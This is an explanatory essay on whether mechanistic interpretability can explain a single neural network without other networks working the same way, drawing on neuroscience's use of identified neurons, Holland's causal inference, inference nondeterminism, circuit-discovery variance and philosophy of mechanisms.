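# Does understanding one neural network require other networks to work the same way inside?

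## Why neuroscience compares many animals and interpretability can study one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. They borrow much from neuroscience, including the words "neuron" and "circuit" and the habit of switching parts off to see what those parts do. Neuroscientists who explain a circuit usually study many animals of one species and rely on finding the same cells in each, while interpretability researchers often study a single network. Whether one network is enough depends on why neuroscientists compare animals and on what people want to know about the network. Many interpretability researchers hope their explanations will help to detect and control dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and some of the systems they worry about do not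 exist yet.

### Inside a network

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, then adds up the results and a constant. In a common design, it outputs the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A neuron of this kind with inputs a₁, a₂ and so on computes max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b), where each w is a weight and b is the constant. The output is the neuron's *activation*. In a finished network, the weights stay the same while the activations change with each input, such as an image or a sentence.

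Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to reduce the network's errors. The *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance choices in this process, such as the starting weights. Running the same program on the same data with a new seed produces a network with different weights. A *model instance* is one trained network with one fixed set of weights. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), a study of what experiments can establish about a network's inner workings, examines six instances. One is GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI. The other five have the same layout as GPT-2 small, share one training recipe, and differ from each other only in the seed.

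A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes some of the best-known examples, from an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. Its "curve detectors" are neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. The neurons in each family are tuned to different orientations and together cover the full circle.

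Often a feature does not correspond to a single neuron. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. Researchers therefore look for *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. To measure how strongly a feature is present, they multiply each neuron's activation by its weight in the direction and add the products. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and helps cause its expression. It treats straight directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

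A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, the full curve detectors draw mainly on cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. Olah and colleagues found that the weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation are positive along a curve and zero or slightly negative around it. At each point along the later neuron's curve, a short piece of curve running the same way raises its activation. Early detectors of the opposite orientation lower its activation through negative weights.

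An *intervention* changes some internal part of the network to see what that part causes. In an *ablation*, researchers switch the part off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a finer method, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on a different input and measures how the output changes. Suppose two sentences differ only in a name, and researchers copy one component's activation from the second sentence into the run on the first. If the network's answer changes to the second name, that component helps carry the name.

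Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in one network detect curves. They generated images from scratch to excite the neurons, and the images contained curves. They also looked through photographs that excited the neurons, tested the neurons on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped firing and the next one in the family started. They worked out from the incoming weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that the later neurons which use the detectors respond to curved things such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a replacement by hand and got much the same behaviour. None of these arguments depends on evidence from other networks. In the same essay, they also claim that similar features form in other networks, but they make that claim separately and call the evidence for it anecdotal.

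### Stereotypy and the jobs it does

*Neurophysiology goes wild*, following the neuroscientist Eric Kandel, defines an identified neuron as a nerve cell that researchers can find in each individual of a species. Stereotypy means that such neurons, and the connections between them, recur from animal to animal. *Invertebrate neurophylogeny*, a glossary for comparative anatomists, lists insects and other arthropods, segmented worms, molluscs and flatworms among the groups that have individually identifiable neurons. A page from Southern Illinois University adds at least some vertebrates.

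Recognising the cell requires separate evidence. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues* (Lillvis, Gunaratne and Katz, 2012) showed how to identify a neuron called C2 in the sea slug *Tritonia* without recording from it. C2 is a white cell on the upper surface of one part of the brain. Its axon (the long fibre that carries its signals) crosses to the opposite side, and chemical markers confirm its identity.

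Once researchers can say "this is C2" in any animal, they use the fact for several quite different purposes.

The most obvious reason neuroscientists compare many animals is to pool data. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the head of a millimetre-long worm one at a time and recorded which other neurons responded. Each worm spent at most 40 minutes under the microscope and received one stimulus every 30 seconds, or about 80 in total. The head contains 188 neurons, so no single worm could have supplied the whole map. By combining data from 113 worms, the team covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head, measuring each between one and 59 times. Combining the data makes sense only if neurons with the same name in different worms are counterparts.

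Researchers cannot readily pool data across animals when neurons lack agreed identities. Frady and Kristan (2012), in *Utilizing multi-functional neuronal responses during different behaviors to uniquely identify all neurons*, faced this problem in the leech, where more than 70% of the neurons in each nerve centre had no agreed identity. They tried to match cells between animals by their patterns of response during swimming, crawling and other behaviours. Pooling can also mislead when the identities are secure. *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* describes a worm neuron, RIML, whose average activity across animals during backward movement does not match its activity in any of the animals averaged.

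A second use of identified neurons is to continue work in another animal when the original neuron can no longer be studied. Electrodes come out, animals die, and some measurements destroy the cell. For example, researchers remove a sea slug neuron's cell body to find out which genes it has switched on. Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues (2022), in *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*, a review of work on sea slugs, note that researchers can make hundreds of recordings from "the same" neuron in different animals.

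Laboratories also need a common object to build on one another's results. Sprague, Rusch and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying community-wide whole-brain imaging datasets enables robust automated neuron identification*, combined 118 recordings of worm brains from five laboratories. Every cell in this worm has a fixed identity, yet matching cells across laboratories was hard. An earlier program for naming neurons, built from ten worms, had named about 86% of head neurons correctly on its original data, but it averaged 41% on the combined recordings, which came from different microscopes and settings. Training on the larger collection improved it and two other programs. So stereotypy made it possible for laboratories to build on one another's work on the worm, but each laboratory still had to establish that its cell was the same as the one described in another's paper.

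Anatomical and physiological data usually come from different animals too. To map wiring at the level of single synapses (the contacts where one neuron acts on another), anatomists slice a dead animal and image the slices with an electron microscope. Randi and colleagues used existing wiring diagrams of the worm to simulate how signals should spread, then compared the results with their recordings. Over all neuron pairs, the simulation predicted the size of the responses worse than a single average value would have, and adjusting the strength and sign of each connection to fit the recordings helped only somewhat. The team traced part of the gap to chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, which a wiring diagram leaves out. Responses matched the anatomy better in worms with a mutation that blocks one route for such signals. But the responses also varied between animals, and Randi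 and colleagues list differences in wiring among the likely reasons. Because the anatomy and the activity came from different worms, it is difficult to say how much of the mismatch those differences explain.

Finally, neuroscientists compare animals to support claims about a species. Randel, Shahidi and colleagues (2015), in *Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome*, had already mapped the visual circuit of one three-day-old larva of a marine worm. To see how similar the circuit is across individuals, they mapped it in a second larva from the same batch, covering 106 neurons and the muscles and beating hairs they drive. All the cell types recurred. The connection strengths between groups of cells had a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. One motor neuron had the same oddly lopsided connections in both larvae, which made the pattern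 hard to dismiss as an accident of one animal.

The second larva also led the team to reinterpret five cells in the first. They had not sectioned the first larva's trunk, and had classed 11 of the larva's cells as motor neurons although five of these made no contact with any muscle or other effector. They had assumed that the missing contacts lay further back. When they sectioned the whole of the second larva, they found a type of neuron that runs into the trunk without driving muscles, and concluded that the five cells were probably of this type. A complete record of the first larva would have made this correction unnecessary, but the team could not have found that the circuit recurs without examining another larva.

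We can sort the other jobs with the same test. Suppose a neuroscientist could read every connection and its strength in one animal, record every cell for as long as necessary, return the animal to an earlier state, and give colleagues exact copies of it.

| Job of stereotypy | Why one animal does not suffice today | With perfect access to one animal |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling recordings | Each session is short and covers few cells or stimuli | No longer needed to describe that animal |
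| Returning to "the same" neuron later | The animal dies, the probe comes out, or the measurement destroys the cell | No longer needed |
| Letting laboratories build on one another | Each laboratory has its own animals | No longer needed, since all could study copies |
| Joining anatomy to physiology | Wiring diagrams come from dead animals, recordings from living ones | No longer needed, since both come from one animal |
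| Supporting claims about the species | One animal may be unusual | Still needed |

Four of the five jobs exist because researchers can't examine any one animal fully, so they use many animals in its place. The fifth would remain necessary however good microscopes became, because it involves a claim about animals that nobody has examined. This division depends on the researcher's purpose, though. A researcher who pools recordings to learn the average response in worms is already making a claim about the species, and would need many worms even with perfect instruments.

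### Two sea slugs

The sea slug *Tritonia* escapes from predatory sea stars by swimming, bending its whole body up and down for about a minute. Any noxious touch reliably triggers the swim. The rhythm comes from one of the best-understood circuits behind a whole behaviour, which has three types of identified neuron: C2, the dorsal swim interneurons (DSI) and the ventral swim interneuron (VSI). Researchers can take the brain out, stimulate a nerve and record the same rhythm. Models built from the measured properties of these neurons and their synapses also produce it.

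In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut a bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two sides of the *Tritonia* brain. The animals swam similarly before the cut, but afterwards some barely swam while others were only slightly impaired. In one pair, the animal with the cut made five body bends and its uncut partner made six; in another pair, the cut abolished the swim. The spread in the number of bends, relative to the average, tripled from 0.21 to 0.64, but barely changed in animals that had the operation without the cut. Isolated brains also varied in their response, with one going from six bursts of VSI activity to two and another from six to five. Although the impairment varied by degree, Tamvacakis and colleagues later summarised the cut in a review as disabling swimming in about half of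 the animals.

The cause was in the synapses from C2 to VSI. The rhythm depends on C2 exciting VSI, and in an intact brain most of that excitation arrives at the far end of VSI, beyond the bundle. C2 also acts on VSI near the cell body, through a mix of excitation and inhibition that varies from slug to slug. This variation makes no visible difference while the far connection works. After the cut, only the near connection remains, and in slugs where its inhibition is strong, C2 can no longer excite VSI enough to maintain the rhythm.

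Sakurai and colleagues then tested the correlation by raising and lowering the inhibition with a dynamic clamp, a device that injects current into a neuron to imitate a stronger or weaker synapse. The damage from the lesion rose and fell with the inhibition, but normal operation did not change.

So animals can behave the same way with different circuits, even in a species famous for its stereotypy. The differences were already large before the cut. One standard burst of C2 activity set off anywhere from zero to 58 spikes in VSI, depending on the animal, and this number had no detectable relation to how long the animal's swim rhythm lasted. Anyone who compared only the swimming, or checked only that the three neuron types were present, would have judged the slugs the same. Tamvacakis and colleagues find it ironic that the differences came to light only because the neurons are so consistent.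 When C2 can be identified unmistakably, a difference in its synapse must be a difference between animals and not a mix-up between cells.

Another puzzle in the same circuit went the opposite way. The DSI neurons release serotonin, a chemical that alters the strength of synapses. When researchers applied serotonin to *Tritonia* brains, it strengthened VSI's synapses in some brains and weakened them in others. This looked like a difference between individuals, and it went unexplained for almost six years.

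The effect depended on each neuron's recent activity. If VSI fires at five spikes per second for a few seconds, its synapses can become up to twice as strong. A burst of DSI activity afterwards undoes that strengthening. If the synapses are at their ordinary strength, the same burst has no lasting effect. Timing also matters, because a DSI burst about five seconds before the next VSI spike briefly strengthens the synapse whatever its state, but a burst 25 seconds before does not. The same animal could therefore show strengthening, weakening or no change. Testing more animals would have given a more accurate estimate of how often each result occurs, but it would not have explained why the results differed. Researchers found the reason by putting a single synapse into a known state and measuring it again.

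The related slug *Pleurobranchaea* is a plainer case. Fewer than 30% of these animals respond to a noxious stimulus by swimming on a given day, and each animal's readiness to swim changes from day to day. Brains removed from the animals vary in the same way, so the cause is in the brain. Serotonin strengthens the output of A1, this species' counterpart of C2, only in brains that produce the swim rhythm. A1 neurons from animals that swam on the day of testing had two serotonin receptor genes switched on, while those from animals that did not swim had no detectable activity in any serotonin receptor gene.

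Researchers could not use repeated measurement for this last step. They can test one slug's swimming on different days, but they can remove a given A1 cell only once. The claim that the receptor genes switch on and off *within* an animal is therefore an inference from repeated tests of behaviour and single measurements of cells from different animals. The inference is reasonable. Tamvacakis and colleagues leave open what drives the changes and how often neuroscientists have mistaken variation within individuals for variation between them.

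### Two positions on similarity between networks

One position in interpretability starts from the fact that researchers have better access to artificial networks than neuroscientists have to brains. Anyone who has a network's weights can read every connection, record every activation and repeat any experiment on the unchanged network. Chris Olah, lead author on *Zoom In*, described these advantages in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He added that neuroscientists soon lose access to any particular neuron they report on, while network researchers in different places can all study the same model. People who hold this position conclude that interpretability doesn't need stereotypy to make up for poor access, as neuroscience does. In their view, an explanation of one network should be judged by evidence about that network. Even if no other network worked the same way,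 the explanation would be just as true, and just as useful to someone deciding whether to release that model. On this view, similarity between networks matters only when somebody wants to apply a finding from one to another.

The other position is that safety work depends on the same mechanisms recurring across networks, because developers keep replacing their models and must choose training methods and safeguards before they can examine the next one. The claim that separately trained networks form the same features and circuits is called *universality*. Olah and colleagues accept that research on circuits could continue if universality proved false, but they compare the result to a biology in which every species had its own unrelated set of cell parts. Researchers would have to pick out a few models "of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year. Barez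 and colleagues separate a weak form of universality, in which networks arrive at the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They warn that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to carry over to others. On this view, researchers who explain finished networks one at a time have to start again with each release, and their work offers little help with a model that is still in training.

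## How exactly one network can be measured again

The case for studying a single network starts with how well it can be measured. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah lists six ways network researchers have it easier than neuroscientists. They can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue. They know how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, which a map of a brain's wiring does not show. They can hold neurons at chosen values or change single weights. And when they generate an image to excite a neuron, everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron probably responds to the whole head, not just an ear.

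Networks like InceptionV1 also have fewer distinct parts than a brain, because they apply the same weights at every position in an image. Olah counts about 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1's early vision layers, compared with about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers everywhere can also study the same neuron. Olah's example is InceptionV1's unit 4c:447, which detects cars in every copy of the file.

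Olah wrote the note to encourage researchers to use these advantages and did not discuss whether networks resemble one another. Good access to a network does not by itself show that studying one network is enough. The missing step in the argument comes from a standard statistical account of cause and effect.

### Seeing both outcomes in one unit

The statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on a single unit, such as a person or a plot of land. In a common notation, the effect on unit i is

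Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

where Yᵢ(1) is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome if it does not. Researchers normally see only one of the two. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the old one, so nobody can observe what difference the new course made to that child. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

One way to estimate the missing outcome is to find two units that would respond alike, treat one, and observe the other untreated. Holland called the assumption that the units would respond alike *unit homogeneity*. Stereotypy makes it plausible for animals, since the neuron C2 in one sea slug can stand in for C2 in another. The assumption can still fail. Slugs that had swum alike responded differently when Sakurai and colleagues cut the same nerve bundle in each.

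Researchers can also measure the same unit twice, with and without the treatment. For example, they can learn what a light switch does by flicking it and comparing the room before and after. This requires two assumptions. First, the untreated outcome must be the same whenever they measure it (*temporal stability*), which fails if the light flickers by itself. Second, an earlier trial must not change the unit enough to affect a later one (*causal transience*). This fails for the synapses of the neuron VSI in *Tritonia*, because firing strengthens them.

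If units differ from one another and also change over time, researchers can estimate a treatment's average effect instead of its effect on one unit. They randomly assign many units to treatment or no treatment, and subtract one group's mean outcome from the other's. Holland pointed out that if the effect varies a lot between units, the average may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest, however carefully researchers estimate it.

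A trained network with fixed weights is close to ideal for repeated measurement. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of ablation in language models, treats a network as a causal model in which the input determines every internal value. An intervention replaces the rule for one component with a constant and leaves the other rules unchanged. Running the network does not alter its weights, so the first run does not affect the second, as long as the software starts each run afresh.

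An invented example shows what this saves. Suppose neuroscientists silence one neuron in each of several animals and measure how far the firing rate of a motor nerve drops. The drop varies between animals with a standard deviation of 4 spikes per second. The standard error, which indicates how far the sample's average is likely to be from the true average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of animals. A standard error of 1 spike per second therefore takes 16 animals, since 4/√16 = 1, and halving it takes 64. If the researchers can't measure the same animal before and after, and the firing rate itself has a standard deviation of 4 spikes per second between animals, a standard error of 1 takes 32 treated animals and 32 untreated ones, since √(4²/32 + 4²/32) = 1.

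A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Suppose the score for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" is 7.3. Researchers then switch off one *attention head*, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens, and run the same prompt again. The score falls to 6.1, so the head's effect is 7.3 − 6.1 = 1.2. This effect has no standard error, because the researchers have observed both Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) for the unit they asked about. Training sixteen more instances of the model would not make the 1.2 more accurate. Averaging over those instances would instead estimate what this kind of training tends to produce.

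### Rounding, batches and the last digits

People who send a language model the same prompt twice often get different answers. Much of this variation is deliberate, because the software turns the model's scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. Researchers can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, a setting called temperature zero, or they can make the draw repeatable by fixing the random seed. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which separates the sources of randomness in AI systems, notes that a seed controls only the draw. The scores can also vary from run to run.

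Repeated measurements vary because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1230 + 4 comes out as 1230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 comes out as 1240. The result depends on the order of the additions, and a language model performs billions of them.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split into 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight that gave it as "New York City". After that, the model was continuing from different text in each group.

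Thinking Machines Lab found that a user's answer depends on how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together, in a *batch*, and chooses a fast way of adding for a batch of that size, so the order of additions changes with the batch size. A common explanation had been that the chips, which carry out many additions at once, might finish them in a different order each time. But when the team repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result was identical to the last bit. When the team fixed the order of additions for all batch sizes, the 1,000 answers were identical too. The fix made the computation slower, and in a separate test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The answers had seemed random because nobody had recorded the batch size, just as an unrecorded condition had made the results seem random in the serotonin puzzle in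 *Tritonia*.

In Holland's terms, a busy server breaks temporal stability, since the outcome depends on when the request arrives. A server can also break causal transience, because it saves work by storing some of what it computed for earlier prompts and reusing it when a new prompt begins with the same words. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this and three other variations on two small language models. They used vLLM, a popular serving program, in its ordinary mode and in a mode designed to make results independent of the batch. The table shows how often the model's scores matched to the last bit.

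| Difference between the two runs | Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B, ordinary | Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other prompts in the batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| Prompt processed whole or in pieces | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Model writes a text, or reads it back | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
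| Earlier work re-used or done afresh | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

The special mode worked perfectly for Llama and badly for Gemma. A second version did better on Gemma but still had mismatches in all four tests. The comparison between writing and reading matters because anyone who feeds a model's finished text back in and records the activations may not get exactly the numbers that produced it.

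Matching to the last bit is a strict test, though, and most mismatches are probably tiny. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the size of the variation in four models on four types of chip. They ran each test question 50 times, varying the other prompts run alongside it, and compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5 points.

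Those figures somewhat understate how much probabilities can vary, because most of the ten tokens had probabilities near zero, where variation hardly shows. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its score minus the other's. If d rises from 0 to 0.1, the probability goes from 50% to 52.5%, but if d rises from 6 to 6.1, it goes only from 99.75% to 99.78%. Fu and colleagues likewise found that the scores varied about equally across the range, but the probabilities varied noticeably only in the middle. So if an ablation on a busy server moves a middling probability, rounding noise could explain a change of two or three points, but not one of 40.

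Researchers who run a model on their own machine can avoid nearly all of this. According to *BlockLock* (2026), ordinary software gives reproducible results if the size and shape of the batch stay the same in all the runs being compared. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes ways to check the outputs of AI providers, notes that if the software adds numbers in a fixed order and the model, program and chip are also the same, a checker can rerun the model and test whether the outputs match exactly. The same weights on another type of chip may still give slightly different numbers.

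Making results exactly repeatable on a shared server slows it down, but less than it used to. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the ordinary time, compared with between 1.67 and 10.3 times for earlier methods. Qin and colleagues built a serving program, also called Vosti, whose scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also gave computer-checked proofs that, when the model and its configuration are fixed, the scores depend only on the text so far. Holland thought that the assumptions behind using a unit twice, temporal stability and causal transience, could not be tested. A scientist might come to believe them through careful work, but could never be certain. For Vosti, both assumptions follow from a proof, provided that the compiler and a few connecting parts work correctly.

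### What an exact effect measures

A measured effect is exact only for the intervention that produced it. Holland stressed that a treatment's effect is always relative to some alternative. To switch off an attention head, researchers may set its output to zero, or replace it with its average over many prompts or its output on one other prompt. In the example of the keys, these three methods might lower the score by 1.2, 0.7 and 2.0 respectively (invented numbers again), and each measurement would be exact.

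The choice of intervention also affects which parts of a network look important. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, added random noise to the inputs of GPT-2 small, then looked for the connections that carried its effect. The set of important connections changed as they increased the noise. Researchers who report a circuit therefore also need to report the intervention they used to find it.

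A component can matter even if removing it has exactly zero effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses cases in which several components cause the same result at once. If either of two components is sufficient, removing just one of them changes nothing, so researchers who test each in turn could wrongly conclude that neither matters. *The Hydra Effect* found something similar in language models, where other components partly compensate for an ablated one.

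Studying more networks would not necessarily expose the mistake. If training tends to produce the same backup arrangement, the same misleading zero will turn up in other networks too. Removing both components from one network would reveal the mistake. Several explanations may still fit every measurement researchers make on a network, but more precise measurement does not solve that problem of interpretation.

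### More prompts than anyone can run

When a network's arithmetic is deterministic, repeating a measurement always returns the same number. Researchers need other prompts to learn more, but there are far too many to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's, allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different prompts of 20 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶. Most of the 10⁹⁴ prompts are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to test.

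The unit in Holland's equation is now one network on one prompt, and researchers can see both outcomes for it. To learn how the network handles a kind of task, they must still average over a population of prompts, as animal studies average over a population of animals. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internal change that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The experiment supports the claim that the change affects refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the change will work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

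The effect of a single component can vary considerably between prompts. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With that much variation, averaging over 100 random prompts gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean, and averaging over 10,000 gives about 0.5%. Running 10,000 prompts is easy for a model of this size, so the average effect of one connection can be measured precisely.

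Whole circuits are harder to measure. An exact measurement takes two runs for every connection on every prompt, so researchers usually rely on fast approximations. In one that Méloux and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts often exceeded its mean. Researchers then keep the connections with the highest average scores, so small errors can change which ones they keep. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts at random from the original set and looked for the circuit again with each, for three models and three tasks. On average, two circuits from the same model and task shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Each model's weights stayed the same, so none of this disagreement came from differences between networks.

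In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced this kind of variation with a better approximation, but found another kind that the approximation could not remove. They gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts testing subject-verb agreement in various sentence patterns. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. In one case, a circuit favoured plural verbs on one prompt, but intervening on it during another prompt favoured singular verbs.

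Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because nobody can try every sentence pattern. This goes further than their evidence, since there may be endless patterns but only a few circuits, and in this example two groups covered all the patterns they tried. Méloux and colleagues also found that rewording the prompts was less disruptive than resampling them, with an overlap of about 80%. The two results are hard to compare because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts to find each circuit and did not reword the prompts for verb agreement. The more secure finding is that researchers have no principled way to tell which patterns use the same circuit, so they cannot be sure that a new sentence will use a circuit they have already examined.

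Averages also hide rare failures, which can matter most for safety. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains why random testing misses them. If a behaviour occurs on far fewer than one in n prompts, a test of n random prompts will almost always find no cases, whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in ten million. A test of a million random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. If users then send the model a billion similar prompts, the behaviour will occur about 100 times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as examples of events too rare for ordinary sampling but near-certain when enough people use a model.

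Full access to a network helps with this problem. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many responses from one model, use its internal activity to judge which are heading towards a failure, and devote more of their samples to continuing those. Neuroscientists cannot return an animal to the middle of an action and let it continue from there 50 times. But even with full access, researchers may not find the prompts that set off a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a method that searches for such prompts, but for the rarest failures it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero.

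"Unlimited exact re-measurement" is therefore true in a narrower sense than the phrase suggests. Researchers who have the weights and control the software and hardware can find the exact effect of a particular intervention on a particular prompt, and others can check it on the same network. People who can use a model only through its developer's service may not be able to do this, nor may people studying a model that its developer has since changed. Claims about untested prompts are uncertain because they generalize from a sample, and this uncertainty can be severe for rare failures. But researchers can test more prompts on the network they are studying, which is a more direct way to learn about it than running those prompts on a hundred other networks.

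## Explaining one individual and explaining a kind

Suppose researchers have measured how every part of GPT-2 small affects its answers to a large set of prompts. Someone could accept all the measurements and still object that they describe only one network, and that an explanation has to cover how things of some kind work. Philosophers of science have argued about a version of this objection for about 25 years, mostly with examples from biology.

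### Mechanisms that work only once

Most of these philosophers belong to a movement called the new mechanism. They hold that biologists usually explain something by finding the mechanism behind it, and rarely by deducing it from laws of nature. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities organized to produce "regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) presents this definition alongside several competing ones.

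A common example is how one neuron signals to another. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the neuron's axon and opens channels that let in calcium. The calcium causes tiny sacs to fuse with the cell membrane and release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap between the cells. This counts as a mechanism under the 2000 definition only if the steps always or usually follow one another under the same conditions.

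Bogen (2005) argued in *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* that a cause can produce an effect without producing it regularly. Neurotransmitter release, for example, fails more often than it succeeds. When a release does occur, the calcium caused it, however many earlier pulses failed. Some hidden regularity may determine which pulses succeed, but Bogen called that belief "an article of faith", in a passage that Krickel quotes in *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*.

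Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, went further and defended mechanisms that operate only once. In 1980, the literary critic Roland Barthes was on his way home from a lunch in Paris when a laundry truck hit him, and he died. Chance brought Barthes and the truck together, and the same arrangement will not recur. Glennan still calls it a mechanism, because the way each part acted on the next is covered by general knowledge, such as the fact that heavy moving objects injure people. We can use the same knowledge to decide which details belong in the explanation, which should include the truck's solidity and momentum but not the name of the laundry on its side.

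*Mechanisms, singular and general* (2018) raises the same question about a crane that collapsed after a chain of small failures, and notes that most theorists of mechanisms want some repeatability. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers have since adopted a minimal definition that includes mechanisms that work once or irregularly. This definition requires only parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. By that definition, an account of one network is a mechanistic explanation, and so is an account of a single answer it gave.

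A loose definition settles the question too easily, though, because the philosophers who wanted regularity had reasons for it. *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation* (Andersen, 2011) gives two. Regularity helps to distinguish a mechanism from the other causal processes around it, and it allows explanations to support generalizations. Andersen accepts that mechanisms often fail, and asks only for some kind of regularity somewhere in the mechanism. The paper adds that scientists want to explain how neurons fire in general, not what happened when one neuron fired once.

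In *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms*, Lane DesAutels argued for a definition of mechanisms that requires some regularity but allows for chance. If mechanisms must be fully regular, too few processes qualify for the concept to be useful. If they need no regularity at all, knowing a mechanism no longer helps anyone predict or intervene. The concern about prediction matters most for AI. Someone investigating an accident may want to know only why a model gave one particular answer, but someone deciding whether to release the model needs an explanation that also covers answers it has yet to give.

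Krickel leaves open whether one-off chains of causes deserve the name "mechanism" and asks what makes a general explanation true. Requiring a mechanism to succeed more than half the time would be arbitrary, and would rule out neurotransmitter release. Krickel compares frequencies instead. Mechanism A explains phenomenon B if at least one of two conditions holds:

- A produces B more often than it produces any other phenomenon.
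- B comes from A more often than from any other mechanism.

Cancer meets the second condition. Most cells with damaged DNA never lead to cancer, but cancer comes from DNA damage and the abnormal cell division that follows. No other mechanism accounts for more cases.

### Many occasions and many individuals

In this dispute, "in general" can mean across many individuals or across many occasions. Glennan remarks that countless neurons signal across synapses, and that they fire countless times. Biologists seldom need to separate the number of neurons from the number of firings because they usually have plenty of both, but one number can be large while the other is small.

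| | One occasion each | Many occasions each |
|---|---|---|
| **One individual** | The accident that killed Barthes | The eruptions of Old Faithful; GPT-2 small choosing verbs in thousands of sentences |
| **Many individuals** | Tadpoles turning into frogs | Neurons releasing neurotransmitter |

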